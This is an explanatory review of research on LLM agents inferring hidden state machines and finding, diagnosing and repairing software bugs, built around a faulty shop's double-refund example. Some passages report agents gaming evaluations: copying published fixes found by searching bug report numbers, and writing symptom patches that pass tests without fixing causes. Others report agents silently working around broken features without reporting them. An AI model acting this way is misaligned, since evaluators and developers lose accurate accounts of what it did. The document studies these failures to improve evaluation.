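Every counterexample leads L* to at least one new state, so L* never needs more equivalence queries than the machine has states. For a machine with n states and k actions, the total number of queries grows at most in proportion to kn²m, where m is the length of the longest counterexample. TTT, a 2014 successor, needs on the order of kn² + n log m queries, so long counterexamples add far fewer queries. *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) notes that researchers have extended L* to machines that return more than yes or no.

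A tester can't make equivalence queries on a real product, though. They have to run a large number of test sequences instead, and might never try the one that would reveal an error in the inferred state machine.

### Eighty hidden machines

In *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*, Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same task as L*. They generated 80 random machines with 2 to 9 states, each of which accepts some strings of the letters a and b and rejects the rest. Six models could make membership and equivalence queries through two tools. For each machine, a model could make at most twice as many queries as the better of L* and TTT needed.

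The classic algorithms solved every machine. Of the machines with 4 or 5 states, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 85% and Gemini 3 Flash, which reasoned at only some of the steps, solved 15%. The three models without reasoning solved no machine with 4 or more states. No model solved more than 25% of the machines with 8 or 9 states.

In its successful runs on these largest machines, Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 45.8% more queries than TTT. With 20 machines in each size group, that average covers at most five runs, and it excludes any machine that Gemini could have solved only by exceeding the query budget. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved none of the 80 machines when its budget was the number of queries the better classic algorithm needed, but solved 55% with twice that budget.

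None of the models copied the classic algorithms' queries. One of the hidden machines accepts every string with at least one b, which is our faulty shop with b in place of `pay()`. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved it with three equivalence queries, guessing that the machine accepts nothing, then everything, then strings containing a b. L* needed six queries and TTT needed nine. Guessing like this works well when a machine has a short description, but a random nine-state machine usually won't have one. In 92.5% of cases, Gemini submitted complete machines more times than a classic algorithm would ever need to.

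### Poor questions or poor use of the answers?

An agent can fail because it asked the wrong questions or because it drew the wrong conclusion from the answers. To separate the two, Menaged and colleagues gave the evidence from each failed run to three older algorithms that build a machine from a fixed set of examples. If any of them found the hidden machine, the agent had enough evidence, so the researchers counted a reasoning failure. Otherwise they counted a planning failure. All the models had both kinds, but planning failures made up most of the weaker models' failures and a smaller share of the stronger models' failures.

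The division is rough, because the algorithms may miss a machine that the evidence does determine, or guess correctly from evidence that fits several machines. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025), which studied a similar task with older models, found that the experiments a model chose helped mainly that model. So if an algorithm fails to identify the machine from an agent's evidence, that is only a weak sign that the evidence was poor.

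A simpler measure also suggests that agents use evidence poorly. Menaged and colleagues counted queries that couldn't give the agent new information, such as a string it had already tried or a proposed machine that contradicted an earlier answer. After about 60 steps, roughly 20% of queries were of this kind even for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the most consistent model, whereas the classic algorithms never make them.

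The setup made consistency hard, however. At each step, the agent saw its earlier queries and the answers but not its earlier reasoning, so it had to infer the machine's structure again each time. It also couldn't write code. A coding agent could write L* in a few dozen lines, connect it to the two tools and solve all 80 machines. The results show how well these models keep track of the evidence without code or their earlier reasoning, which is a poor guide to what an agent with a normal harness can do.

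Random machines also have no meaningful names. In our shop, the name `refund()` suggests what should happen, which would help an agent guess well. It might also lead the agent to describe the shop's rules instead of its behaviour.

### When the agent can write a program

Nobody seems to have rerun this test with newer models or with code tools, but similar tests cover both. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) has 70 small text games with hidden rules and goals. In one game, knaves tell the truth when knights outnumber them. In this test, the models could keep their reasoning from one turn to the next where the provider allowed it. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 games. When the researchers told it the rules, it won 69, so its main difficulty was finding the rules. Claude Opus 5, a newer model, won 50 without being told the rules. Each game was won on a first attempt by at least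 one person, though this doesn't show how well a typical person would do.

Access to code tools did not help by itself. Battleday and colleagues tested three models on the 20 hardest games, with and without general-purpose agent harnesses, and none did better with a harness.

A harness that requires the agent to use code in a particular way does much better. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents write their understanding of an environment as a program that predicts what each action will do. The harness runs this program on the full history so far and lists the wrong predictions. The agent can then use the program to search for a plan before acting in the real environment. If a prediction fails during the plan, the harness stops the agent.

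With this harness, GPT-6 Astra won all 21 public DiG-bench games at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 19 in the basic harness. At medium reasoning, it won 19 instead of 11. Zeng and colleagues also used the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual puzzles without instructions. Agents are scored on how many levels they complete and how few actions they take compared with first-time human players. Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Claude Code and 99.2% with Schema.

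The researchers then removed parts of the harness, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten longest of these games.

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No check against past evidence | 62.3% |
| No search for plans inside the program | 59.2% |
| Notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No stop after a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

Without the check against past evidence, one agent changed its program to fit the current level, and the program's agreement with everything recorded so far fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. Menaged's agents made the same mistake when they submitted machines that contradicted earlier answers. Another agent, running without the stop, assumed it could refuel at the same station twice. After its first wrong prediction, it took 42 more actions, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy.

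Keeping the original evidence may help for the same reason, but the results are mixed. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had agents play each of 20 games with unfamiliar rules several times. Some agents kept complete records of earlier attempts, while others reduced them to lessons or other summaries. Complete records worked best for Kimi K3, but two of the other methods reached higher scores with Opus 5. In one of those Opus 5 runs, the agent tried to combine ingredients, failed, and wrote itself a rule against many other combinations, including one that would have worked.

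An agent using Schema on our faulty shop would probably begin with a program that refuses a second refund, because shops normally do. When it called pay, refund, refund, the second refund would succeed, and the agent would revise its program until it matched the shop. The finished program would therefore allow both refunds. To report a bug, the agent would also have to notice that the shop's rules forbid this. It still couldn't tell a developer that `refund()` tests `paid_at`, because a shop that stored a yes-or-no flag for payment would give the same responses.

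## At which step do agents lose a bug they have reached?

An agent can make our faulty shop pay a second refund and still not report a bug, because it sees nothing wrong with the payment. It gets the same pass rate as an agent that never opened the refund page. Stage-by-stage analysis distinguishes the two by dividing each run into steps and recording how far the agent got.

The RIPR model of software testing (reachability, infection, propagation and revealability), which Praphamontripong (2026) teaches at the University of Virginia, follows much the same chain from defect to failure as Zeller's. Its last condition, revealability, is that the tester must look at the part that is wrong.

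An agent also has to realise that what it sees is wrong, explain it and repair it. For the double refund, the stages are:

1. *Reach* the feature by opening the refund page.
2. *Trigger* the failure by refunding the same order twice.
3. *Recognise* that the second payment should not have happened.
4. *Name the cause*, which is that `refund()` and `ship()` test `paid_at` when they should test `state`.
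5. *Repair* both functions without breaking anything else.

### Two hundred bugs without a bug report

*SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 200 real bug fixes from 200 open-source web applications. For each application, agents received the source code from just before the fix, a running copy of that version, a browser and a one-sentence request, such as "Find and fix issues in Focalboard's board sharing and membership." The request named an area of the product without identifying the bug. Each bug appeared only after a series of ordinary user actions.

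Another agent, the verifier, then uses the repaired application through a browser without seeing its code. It runs one test for the bug and one for nearby features, and the repair has to pass both. When Yao and colleagues tried the verifier on the unrepaired applications and on the developers' own fixes, its results were within one percentage point of perfect.

The best of 15 agents, Grok 4.6 in the Cursor harness, passed 59.0% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra passed 56.5% each, and nine agents passed fewer than half.

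To find out where runs failed, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna read the logs of 14 agents. Luna was given a description of each bug, based on the developers' fix, and judged whether the agent had reached the right feature, identified the faulty behaviour and named the cause. The verifier's tests determined whether a run passed the last two stages. Each stage counts only runs that completed all the earlier ones. The right-hand column below is calculated from the averages in the middle column.

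| Stage | Share of all runs | Share of runs that completed the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the feature | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| Identified the wrong behaviour | 50.0% | 66.3% |
| Named the cause | 43.8% | 87.6% |
| Fixed the bug | 41.0% | 93.6% |
| Broke nothing nearby | 40.8% | 99.5% |

Yao and colleagues call recognising the faulty behaviour the biggest bottleneck. At that stage, 25.4% of runs failed, slightly more than the 24.6% that never reached the feature. Another 6.2% failed to name the cause, and 2.8% failed to fix the bug.

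These figures are evidence against a large gap between detection and comprehension in this setting. Agents that recognised a bug named its cause about seven times out of eight, and once they had named the cause, they nearly always fixed the bug. By contrast, Lu and colleagues found that 30% of correct verdicts came with wrong explanations.

The difference between the tests probably explains much of this. An agent can get a yes-or-no verdict right by luck, but in this benchmark it gets credit for recognising a bug only if it identifies the specific misbehaviour, which is very hard to guess. It can also run the application to check its theory.

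In a second experiment, Yao and colleagues described the bug to five of the agents. Those agents passed between 96.0% and 96.5% of the tasks, up from between 35.0% and 51.5%. But the descriptions may have given away part of the diagnosis. According to the Focalboard description, sharing a board should also put it in the new member's default sidebar category, and the code was missing almost exactly that step. An agent told only that a colleague couldn't find a shared board would have had more to work out.

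When agents did get the cause wrong, they tended to pick one that could plausibly produce the symptom, as Agent A did. In the search engine SearXNG, GLM 5.3 Flash noticed that ampersands in search suggestions appeared as HTML code. It blamed the way the browser encodes queries, but the server was converting the characters. In the audiobook manager Audiobookshelf, Qwen 3.8 Flash reproduced a failed attempt to merge two authors. It blamed a case-sensitive lookup, but the merge failed because the program inserted a duplicate entry.

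### Four agents and an empty sidebar

Focalboard is a tool for managing projects on shared boards. Reproducing its bug takes nine steps and two accounts. One user creates a board, shares it with a second user and logs out. The second user logs in and finds the board missing from the sidebar, although a direct link to it works. The program saves the new membership but never adds the board to a sidebar category, and adding one function call fixes the bug.

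Yao and colleagues examined four agents' runs on this task, and all four had seen the sidebar without the board. Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM 5.3 treated it as a bug and fixed it. Claude Opus 5 decided the behaviour was intended, because the project's existing tests expected no change to the sidebar. GPT-6 Astra moved on to other bugs without comment.

Opus 5's conclusion was wrong but not careless, because a program's tests are evidence of what it is supposed to do, and here they agreed with the faulty code. Opus 5 was wrong about the specification, so it could have made this mistake even with a perfect state machine of Focalboard. The benchmark scores only one known bug per task, so any other real bugs Astra fixed did not count toward its score.

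Other runs failed earlier. In Answer, a question-and-answer platform, Grok 4.6 tested accepting answers but never opened a question through its short link, which was the only way to expose the bug. In the online shop AbanteCart, it fixed several problems on the account page but never tried uploading an ID photo, where the bug was.

Spending more time or taking more browser actions didn't reliably raise the pass rate. Grok 4.6 averaged 12 minutes per task and Qwen 3.8 Flash averaged 102, but their pass rates were nearly the same. Qwen 3.8 Max performed 517 browser actions per task and passed only 28% of tasks. But the agents did need to be reminded to use the browser. Without that reminder, GLM 5.3 opened it on only 6 of the 200 tasks, and its pass rate fell from 43.5% to 31.5%.

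### One model in two harnesses

*GUITAR-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures triggering a failure separately from recognising it, a distinction missing from the stages in Yao and colleagues' analysis. The benchmark has 95 defects planted in 20 web applications, following patterns from real bug fixes. A defect was included only if a replayed script produced its symptom in the faulty version and not in the original. The agents saw only screenshots, could take up to 300 actions, and had to report anything that looked wrong.

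Wang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and in a simple harness that gave the model its last three screenshots, its notes and a list of the pages it had visited.

| Measure | Claude Code | Simple harness |
|---|---|---|
| Reached, of all defects | 94.7% | 83.2% |
| Triggered, of those reached | 87.8% | 81.2% |
| Recognised, of those triggered | 87.3% | 61.5% |
| Found, of all defects | 72.6% | 42.1% |

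The biggest difference between Claude Code and the simple harness is in recognition. If Opus 5.5 had recognised triggered defects as often in the simple harness as in Claude Code, it would have found about 59% of all defects. Claude Code produced fewer reports than the simple harness (237 versus 383), so its advantage didn't come from reporting more.

A model's ability to recognise a bug can therefore depend heavily on the software around it. But two other models gained little or nothing from Claude Code. The share of defects found went from 27.4% to 24.2% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 18.9% to 23.2% for GLM-5.3-Flash. Both changes are about as large as the variation between repeated runs in the same harness.

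Some of the failures in the simple harness are basic. One application converted 421 into the Roman numeral CDXX, which is 420. An agent tried this number and noted that the converter "works normally". Another agent created an item and saw that the dialog box stayed open when it should have closed, but assumed the box was meant for creating several items in a row. A third clicked on a contact called Alex John, landed in a chat with someone called Taylor, and typed "Hello Taylor!"

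The agent with the dialog box invented a specification under which the program's behavior was correct. An agent testing our shop could do the same by deciding that the second refund was a goodwill payment.

The hardest defects to find were those whose symptom appears on a different screen from the action that triggers it. In one, a user creates a storage folder and sees the right name in the list, but the activity log on the home page shows another folder's name. To notice this, the agent has to remember which folder it created and compare that with the log. Opus 5.5 in Claude Code found half of these defects and 74.7% of the others, but only eight defects were of this kind.

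### The program's mistake or the agent's?

An agent may notice an unexpected result but blame itself. *GUITester* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this execution-bias attribution. In its example, the "Clear Completed" button in a to-do app doesn't remove the completed tasks, and the model GUI-Owl concludes that its click missed the button. That is possible, since agents do misclick, but the bug goes unreported. In our shop, an agent that saw two refunds might conclude that it had pressed the button twice by accident.

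Gao and colleagues describe a related problem, goal-oriented masking. Developers usually train these agents to complete tasks, so when a button doesn't work, the agent looks for another way to reach its goal and never mentions the button.

Agents attempted 143 tasks in 12 Android apps, with 26 real defects along the way, and had instructions to report anything that seemed wrong. The best agent working alone reached an F1 of 33.35% with three attempts at each task.

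In GUITester, Gao and colleagues' own system, one model only notes that something unexpected has happened. Another reviews the run, with the agent's clicks marked on the screenshots, and decides whether the agent or the program was at fault. GUITester reached an F1 of 48.90%. Splitting the work this way may not explain all of that score, because GUITester also plans extra tests and uses additional models. The agents it was compared with ran on open models that are now old.

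GUITester also sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. It reported a page as broken because the page loaded slowly. In a sports app, it tapped "UFC", arrived in the mixed martial arts (MMA) section and reported a navigation error, apparently because it failed to identify UFC as an MMA competition. Making an agent more likely to treat unexpected behavior as a bug would probably produce more false alarms like these.

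### Repairs without a diagnosis

The stages in Yao and colleagues' analysis are cumulative, so if an agent fixes a bug without naming its cause, the run drops out at the third stage and doesn't count as a repair in the fourth.

The results suggest that runs fairly often passed both tests without getting credit for every earlier stage. The 14 agents in the stage analysis averaged 40.8% at the last stage. Ordinary pass rates are available for 15 agents, and whichever one we leave out, the other 14 passed between 46.9% and 49.1% of the tasks on average. Unless the stage analysis used different runs, at least 6% of all runs, or 13% to 17% of the successful repairs, passed both tests without full credit for the earlier stages.

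An agent could do this in our shop by making every function test `state` for the sake of consistency, which would remove the double refund without the agent knowing about it. Some of these runs may also have contained a diagnosis that Luna missed or the agent never wrote down.

To avoid this problem, an evaluator can record each stage separately and report how many repairs came with and without a diagnosis. By the same calculation, runs with credit for the first three stages passed about 93% of the time, and all other runs passed 11% to 15%. Diagnosis and repair go together, though partly because some bugs are easier both to diagnose and to repair.

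### Grading agents on the bugs they found

The 87.6% in the stage table covers only bugs that the agents had recognised, which are probably easier than the ones they missed. This is a serious problem when comparing agents, because each agent is measured on a different set of bugs, depending on which ones it recognised.

Suppose a larger version of our shop has ten bugs, five easy and five hard. Agent D finds four of the easy ones and explains them all. Agent E finds all ten and explains eight. The evaluator then tells both agents about all ten bugs and asks for explanations again.

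| Measure | Agent D | Agent E |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs found | 4 easy | 5 easy, 5 hard |
| Explained, of the bugs it found | 4 of 4 (100%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Explained, of all ten bugs | 6 of 10 (60%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

When each agent is judged on the bugs it found, D seems to understand bugs better than E, but only because D never had to explain a hard one. Comparing the agents only on the bugs both found wouldn't solve the problem, because those are the four easy bugs D found, and the agents would tie if E could explain all four.

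*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) provides real data of this kind for repairs, using vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. In one setting, agents had to find a vulnerability, demonstrate it with an input that crashes the program, and repair it. In the other, every agent received the same vulnerabilities, each with a crashing input and a record of the crash. The first column of figures below is calculated from the paper's results.

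| Agent | Repaired, of the bugs it found | Repaired, of the common set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 87.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 69% | 58.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | 59% | 77.4% |

(The last two agents took an earlier version of the test, with 615 vulnerabilities instead of 920.)

Four of the five agents did about ten percentage points better on bugs they had found themselves, as we would expect if they mostly found easier bugs. A speaker at the 2025 AI Engineer World's Fair similarly said that agents usually have little trouble patching the bugs they find, but that those bugs are relatively simple.

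Sonnet 4.5 did much worse on bugs it found itself, so the ranking of the last two agents depends on which column we use. Easy bugs can't explain this. Finding and repairing shared one budget of time and money, which could have left too little for repairs, but Sonnet 4.5 gained almost nothing when Shi and colleagues raised the spending limit from $5 to $10. The two settings also differ in how agents got credit, as well as in the choice of bugs, since an agent working alone could get credit for repairing any vulnerability it found.

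Wang and colleagues' repair results have the same limitation. Opus 5.5 repaired 67 of the 69 planted defects it had found, but nobody asked it to repair the 26 it had missed. Yao and colleagues avoided this in the experiment where they described the bugs, because the five agents had to deal with nearly all of them. The agents' pass rate of about 96% is therefore better evidence than the 93.6% in the stage table.

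That experiment still measured repair rather than explanation. An evaluator could compare comprehension fairly by giving every agent the same symptoms and asking for the causes. For our shop, the evaluator might say only that a customer received two refunds for one order, and Agents A, B and C would each give a different answer.

### Where runs fail when the bug is known

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, studied runs in which the agent started with a bug report but failed to fix the bug. They restarted the agent many times from different points in each failed run and counted how often it succeeded. If the agent succeeds in half the restarts from one step and none from the next, it lost the task between those two steps.

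Shen and colleagues' main agent used Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In 35 of 47 failed runs, the largest drop came at or before the agent's first change to the code. They read four runs closely and found that the drop usually came when the agent adopted a wrong diagnosis.

In one of these runs, the agent was working on a spacing bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. It confirmed the bug and read the code for `SubFigure`, and 9 of 32 restarts from that point succeeded. In the next step, it wrongly decided that another part of the library, `GridSpec`, must handle the spacing, and searched for that instead. None of the 32 restarts from there succeeded, even though the search had not changed the program.

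Misunderstanding a known bug can therefore still make a repair fail, even if this is much less common in Yao and colleagues' web applications. Shen and colleagues' result applies only to the tasks they chose, which the agent sometimes solved and sometimes didn't. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success declined over several steps, so no single mistake was responsible.

Shen and colleagues also asked four judge models to read the logs and name the first mistake. In 66% of the cases where a judge named a step, the agent's chance of success didn't drop at that step. Two of the judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each named a mistake in eight of ten runs that had succeeded. Luna's task in Yao and colleagues' analysis was easier, because it was told what the bug was and only had to judge whether the agent had identified it.

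## Does triggering or repairing a bug show that it was understood?

Somebody has to read an agent's explanation to judge whether it names the right cause of a bug. Triggering and repairing the bug can be checked without such judgment, by seeing whether the program crashes on the agent's input and whether the repaired program passes its tests.

The results are objective, but an agent can produce both without knowing the cause.

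### Finding bugs at random

A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program vast numbers of altered or partly random inputs and checks whether it crashes. It does not work out why an input causes a crash.

A fuzzer that generated random sequences of three calls to our order program would soon produce pay, refund, refund. But it wouldn't report the second refund as a bug, because the program doesn't crash. Someone would first have to add a check that stops the program after a second refund, and that person, not the fuzzer, would have recognised the failure. For memory bugs, programmers use ready-made checks called sanitizers, which stop a program when it misuses memory.

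*CRSBench*, a benchmark from the Open Source Security Foundation, compares fuzzers with agents on vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects. An agent gets credit for an input that makes the program crash or sets off a sanitizer. According to *CRSBench Results*, the projects' own fuzzers triggered 80 of 304 vulnerabilities, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 triggered 244. Both had three attempts of up to eight hours each.

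| Triggered by | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Both | 74 |
| Agent only | 170 |
| Fuzzer only | 6 |
| Neither | 54 |

Triggering a bug does not measure comprehension, since the fuzzer triggered six of these bugs that Opus 4.6 did not, and a fuzzer does not understand the bugs it triggers. When OpenSSF ran the two together with shared inputs, they triggered 12 of the 54 bugs that both had missed.

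The agent's lead is some evidence of understanding. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in *SoK*. Its final in August 2025 had 63 vulnerabilities, most of them planted in real projects. Plain fuzzing triggered 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs have to follow more complicated rules. The competitors' systems, most of which used language models to write inputs, triggered some of the others. In several of these cases, an input had to follow a strict file format or pass through several conversions to reach the faulty code. Fuzzing's random changes rarely produce such an input, but a reader of the code can work out what it should look like.

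An agent that triggers a bug has probably understood how data reaches the defect, but it may still not know what the code does wrong with that data. It can try many inputs, as a fuzzer does but with better guesses, until the sanitizer reports a crash.

Failing to trigger a bug is also weak evidence that a system didn't understand it. One vulnerability in the competition crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that tested each input once discarded inputs that could trigger it.

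An evaluator could learn more from the test by asking for two inputs, one that triggers the failure and a similar one that doesn't. This follows Zeller's definition of a cause. Agent A would give simultaneous refund requests as the failing input and requests a week apart as the other, and running both would refute its theory.

### Four patches for the order program

GenProg, an early repair system, works by trial and error, much like a fuzzer. It searches through variants of a faulty program and uses tests to decide which to keep. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Long and Rinard of two later systems of this type. Among the patches these systems could generate, wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Anyone who accepts the first patch that passes is therefore likely to get a wrong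 one, unless something besides the tests guides the search.

Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes a given set of tests. To be correct, it has to make the program behave as intended in every situation, including those the tests don't cover. A symptom patch stops the observed failure without fixing its cause.

The table compares four patches for the order program, with wrong results in bold. All four handle ordinary purchases correctly.

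| Patch | pay, refund, refund | pay, refund, ship, refund | pay, ship, ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle requests one at a time | **two refunds** | **two refunds, one parcel** | **two parcels** |
| `refund()` refuses in REFUNDED | one refund | **two refunds, one parcel** | **two parcels** |
| Permanent "already refunded" mark | one refund | **one refund, one parcel** | **two parcels** |
| `ship()` and `refund()` test `state` | one refund | one refund, no parcel | one parcel |

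The first patch follows from A's explanation and fails even on the reported sequence. The second patch, B's, would pass a test that repeats the customer's complaint, but the bug can still be triggered through `ship()`. The third patch passes any test that only counts refunds.

The last patch follows from C's explanation:

```
ship():    if state is not PAID: refuse
           send the parcel; state = SHIPPED

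refund():  if state is neither PAID nor SHIPPED: refuse
           send the money back; state = REFUNDED
```

A test suite with only the reported sequence and some ordinary purchases would give B's patch, the permanent mark and C's patch the same score.

Such tests are just as inconclusive in a real case. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a bug in `range()`, a PHP function that produces a list of values between two limits. With some combinations of limits, it treated a non-text value as text and crashed. The developers corrected the condition that sorts the limits into types. Another possible patch checks the types just before the point of the crash and reports an error unless both limits are text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's earlier tests, but the second also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed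 to accept. Only a test that the developers added with their fix distinguishes the two patches.

Le and colleagues collected 112 bugs along with the developers' tests for them, which the agents never saw. Newer models were better at stopping the known crash but only marginally better at passing the developers' tests. Instructions on how to build and test a project also made agents better at stopping crashes, by about 20% in C and C++, but didn't bring their patches noticeably closer to what the developers intended.

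An agent can repair a bug without writing the patch. In several runs, agents with web access searched for the bug report number and copied the published fix.

### What reviewers found in accepted patches

Several groups have asked people to review patches that had passed automatic checks. Meta (2025) had security experts review patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had stopped a crash and passed ten minutes of fuzzing. Zhang and colleagues gave the vulnerabilities from the AI Cyber Challenge to Claude Code and to a simpler agent, and two experts reviewed the patches that passed. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) compared their own agent, Kumushi, with OpenAI's Codex on 178 vulnerabilities in C and C++, using GPT-5.2 for both.

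| Study | Agent | Checks passed before review | Rejected or judged symptom patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Meta's patch generator | crash, short fuzzing | 39 of 44 (89%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | simpler agent | crash, project tests | 26 of 57 (46%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Code | crash, project tests | 20 of 53 (38%) |
| Wang and colleagues | Codex | crash, project tests, 12 hours of fuzzing | 34 of 153 (22%) |
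| Wang and colleagues | Kumushi | crash, project tests, 12 hours of fuzzing | 23 of 152 (15%) |

The rates fall from top to bottom, but the checks also get stricter, so the table can't show how much of the drop is due to better models. Meta's generator was also handicapped because it could change only one function, chosen from those active at the moment of the crash, and the defect is often somewhere else.

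The competition patches went wrong in several ways. Some agents stopped an endless loop by capping the number of repetitions, without correcting the condition that should have ended it. One patch stopped a crash in an image library but produced wrong colours along edges. Another created a new bug by removing a line that released memory.

The last two rows exclude patches that failed under fuzzing, so they understate how many patches pass the ordinary checks without removing the cause. Codex produced 174 patches that stopped the original crash and passed the project's tests. Fuzzing found another crashing input for 21 of them, and the reviewers classified 34 more as symptom patches. Together these make up 32% of the 174. For Kumushi, the same calculation gives 26%.

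Reviewers don't always agree on what counts as a cause. Wang and colleagues had three people judge each patch without knowing which agent had written it, and pairs of reviewers agreed 81% of the time on Codex's patches and 86% on Kumushi's. Comparing patches with the developers' own also leaves uncertainty. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports on accepted patches that behaved differently from the developers' patches. Reviewers inspected 77 of these and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but couldn't confidently classify the other 51.

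People write symptom patches too. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which novice programmers' patches passed the tests the programmers were given but failed others. A symptom patch therefore doesn't show that a model lacks an ability that every human programmer has.

### Right cause, wrong patch

Kumushi is based on the assumption that agents write symptom patches partly because they start reading at the crash. It uses a fuzzer to produce many variants of the crashing input, then records which functions run on the way to each crash. It adds functions that could have influenced the crash through shared data, ranks them all, and gives the model the top 20. Kumushi costs about $4 per bug, compared with $0.86 for Codex.

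The automatic checks couldn't distinguish the two agents. On the 144 bugs for which both had a plausible patch, reviewers preferred Kumushi's patch 68 times and Codex's 39 times, with 37 ties. The reviewers also took unrelated edits into account, and the difference in the number of symptom patches alone was not statistically significant.

Three of the cases show that a patch may not closely reflect what an agent has understood. In the audio library libsndfile, the decoder assumes that the block size stated in a file is a multiple of a certain number. Codex wrote down that the program should check this when it opens the file. It then read more code, dropped most of the check, and instead stopped the decoder from writing past the end of its memory. A grader who read Codex's reasoning before this change would have credited it with identifying the cause, but the reviewers classed its patch as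 a symptom patch.

Codex and Kumushi both changed the same place in the code of the XML library libxml2. After an error elsewhere, the parser could move its reading position to before the start of the text. Codex made the parser check whether it had already stopped because of an error, while Kumushi stopped the position from going before the start. The reviewers called only Kumushi's patch a root-cause fix, though neither patch changes the earlier error handling. The two patches would have received the same score if judged only on location.

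Codex did better on mruby, an interpreter for the Ruby language. mruby crashed while running a program, but the defect was in the part that had translated the program beforehand. Codex wrote a small tool to inspect the translated code, saw that an instruction had shifted by one byte, and corrected the translator. Kumushi added a check where the crash occurred, without ever connecting the two parts.

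An agent can also fail to repair a bug even when its diagnosis is partly correct. Wang and colleagues examined 24 bugs that an older agent, PatchAgent, failed to repair in ten attempts each. For 9 bugs, PatchAgent never examined the right place. For another 9, it looked at the right line but edited something else. For the last 6, it worked on the right line but couldn't produce a working patch.

### Pointing to the faulty lines

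If agents can pass by patching the place where a program crashes, an evaluator can instead ask them to locate the defect. *FaultLoc* (ICML 2026) does this for 900 real vulnerabilities. An agent gets a bug report and an input that triggers the bug, and must name the code responsible. The benchmark compares its answer with the lines the developers changed. The best agents reached only 40% overlap with those lines, and they often named the wrong file.

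However, "where the bug is" can mean two things. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes the trigger site, where the unsafe operation happens, from the patch site, where developers changed the code. Scoring agents by the patch site assumes that the developers chose the only right place. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 correct patches in which 45 differed from the developers' patches, some of them in location. In the order program, a developer could put one state check in front of both `ship()` and `refund()` without changing either function. An agent that named the two functions would then get no credit for a good diagnosis. So 40% overlap doesn't mean that agents misunderstood 60% of the bugs, although naming the wrong file is stronger evidence of misunderstanding.

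*From Trace to Line* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests T2L-Agent on 50 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. The agent can run the program and see where it crashes. It gets credit for detection if it flags the right section of code, and for localization if it names the exact lines the developers changed. The table gives average scores in percent for five of the models.

| Model | Detection | Localization |
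|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.3 | 41.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.0 | 38.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.9 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.3 | 22.6 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 37.4 | 5.9 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini detect equally well, but GPT-5 finds almost twice as many of the faulty lines. A test of detection alone would not have shown this difference. T2L-Agent's best setup scored 58.0% on detection and 54.8% on localization.

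These models are all from 2025 or earlier, and some of the scores are odd. For one group of memory bugs, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.3% for detection and 31.6% for localization, which would be impossible if an agent had to find the right section before it could score for the lines. The localization score is the share of faulty lines that the agent names, so wrong guesses don't lower it, and an agent can raise it by naming more lines.

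CRSBench provides indirect evidence from newer models. Three agents (Claude Code with Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro) tried to repair every vulnerability in the benchmark. Each patch had to withstand several triggering inputs, including variants, and pass the project's functional tests. Each agent succeeded in 86% to 87% of its attempts. OpenSSF then sorted the attempts by how close the developers' patch was to the top line of the crash report.

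| Developers' patch | Success |
|---|---|
| On the same line as the crash | 85.5% |
| In the same function | 89.6% |
| In the same file | 88.2% |
| Elsewhere | 80.8% |

Success was also lower when the developers' patch changed 14 lines or more (75.1%) or consisted of at least three separate pieces (78.5%).

Success falls by only five to nine percentage points in the last row. It would collapse if agents only patched the crash site and the tests always caught those patches. The agents may be good at tracing a crash back to a distant cause, or many of their symptom patches may pass even these stricter tests. OpenSSF reports no human review of the patches, so we can't tell from its results which explanation is right. The reviews of Codex and Kumushi suggest that at least some of the patches are symptom patches.

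### Inputs the agent has never seen

An agent that can see a test may write a patch that fits only that test. Wu and colleagues therefore separate tests that influence a repair from tests that evaluators hold back until the agent has finished. In the shop example, the agent might get a test that runs the sequence "pay, refund, refund", while the evaluator holds back one that runs "pay, refund, ship, refund".

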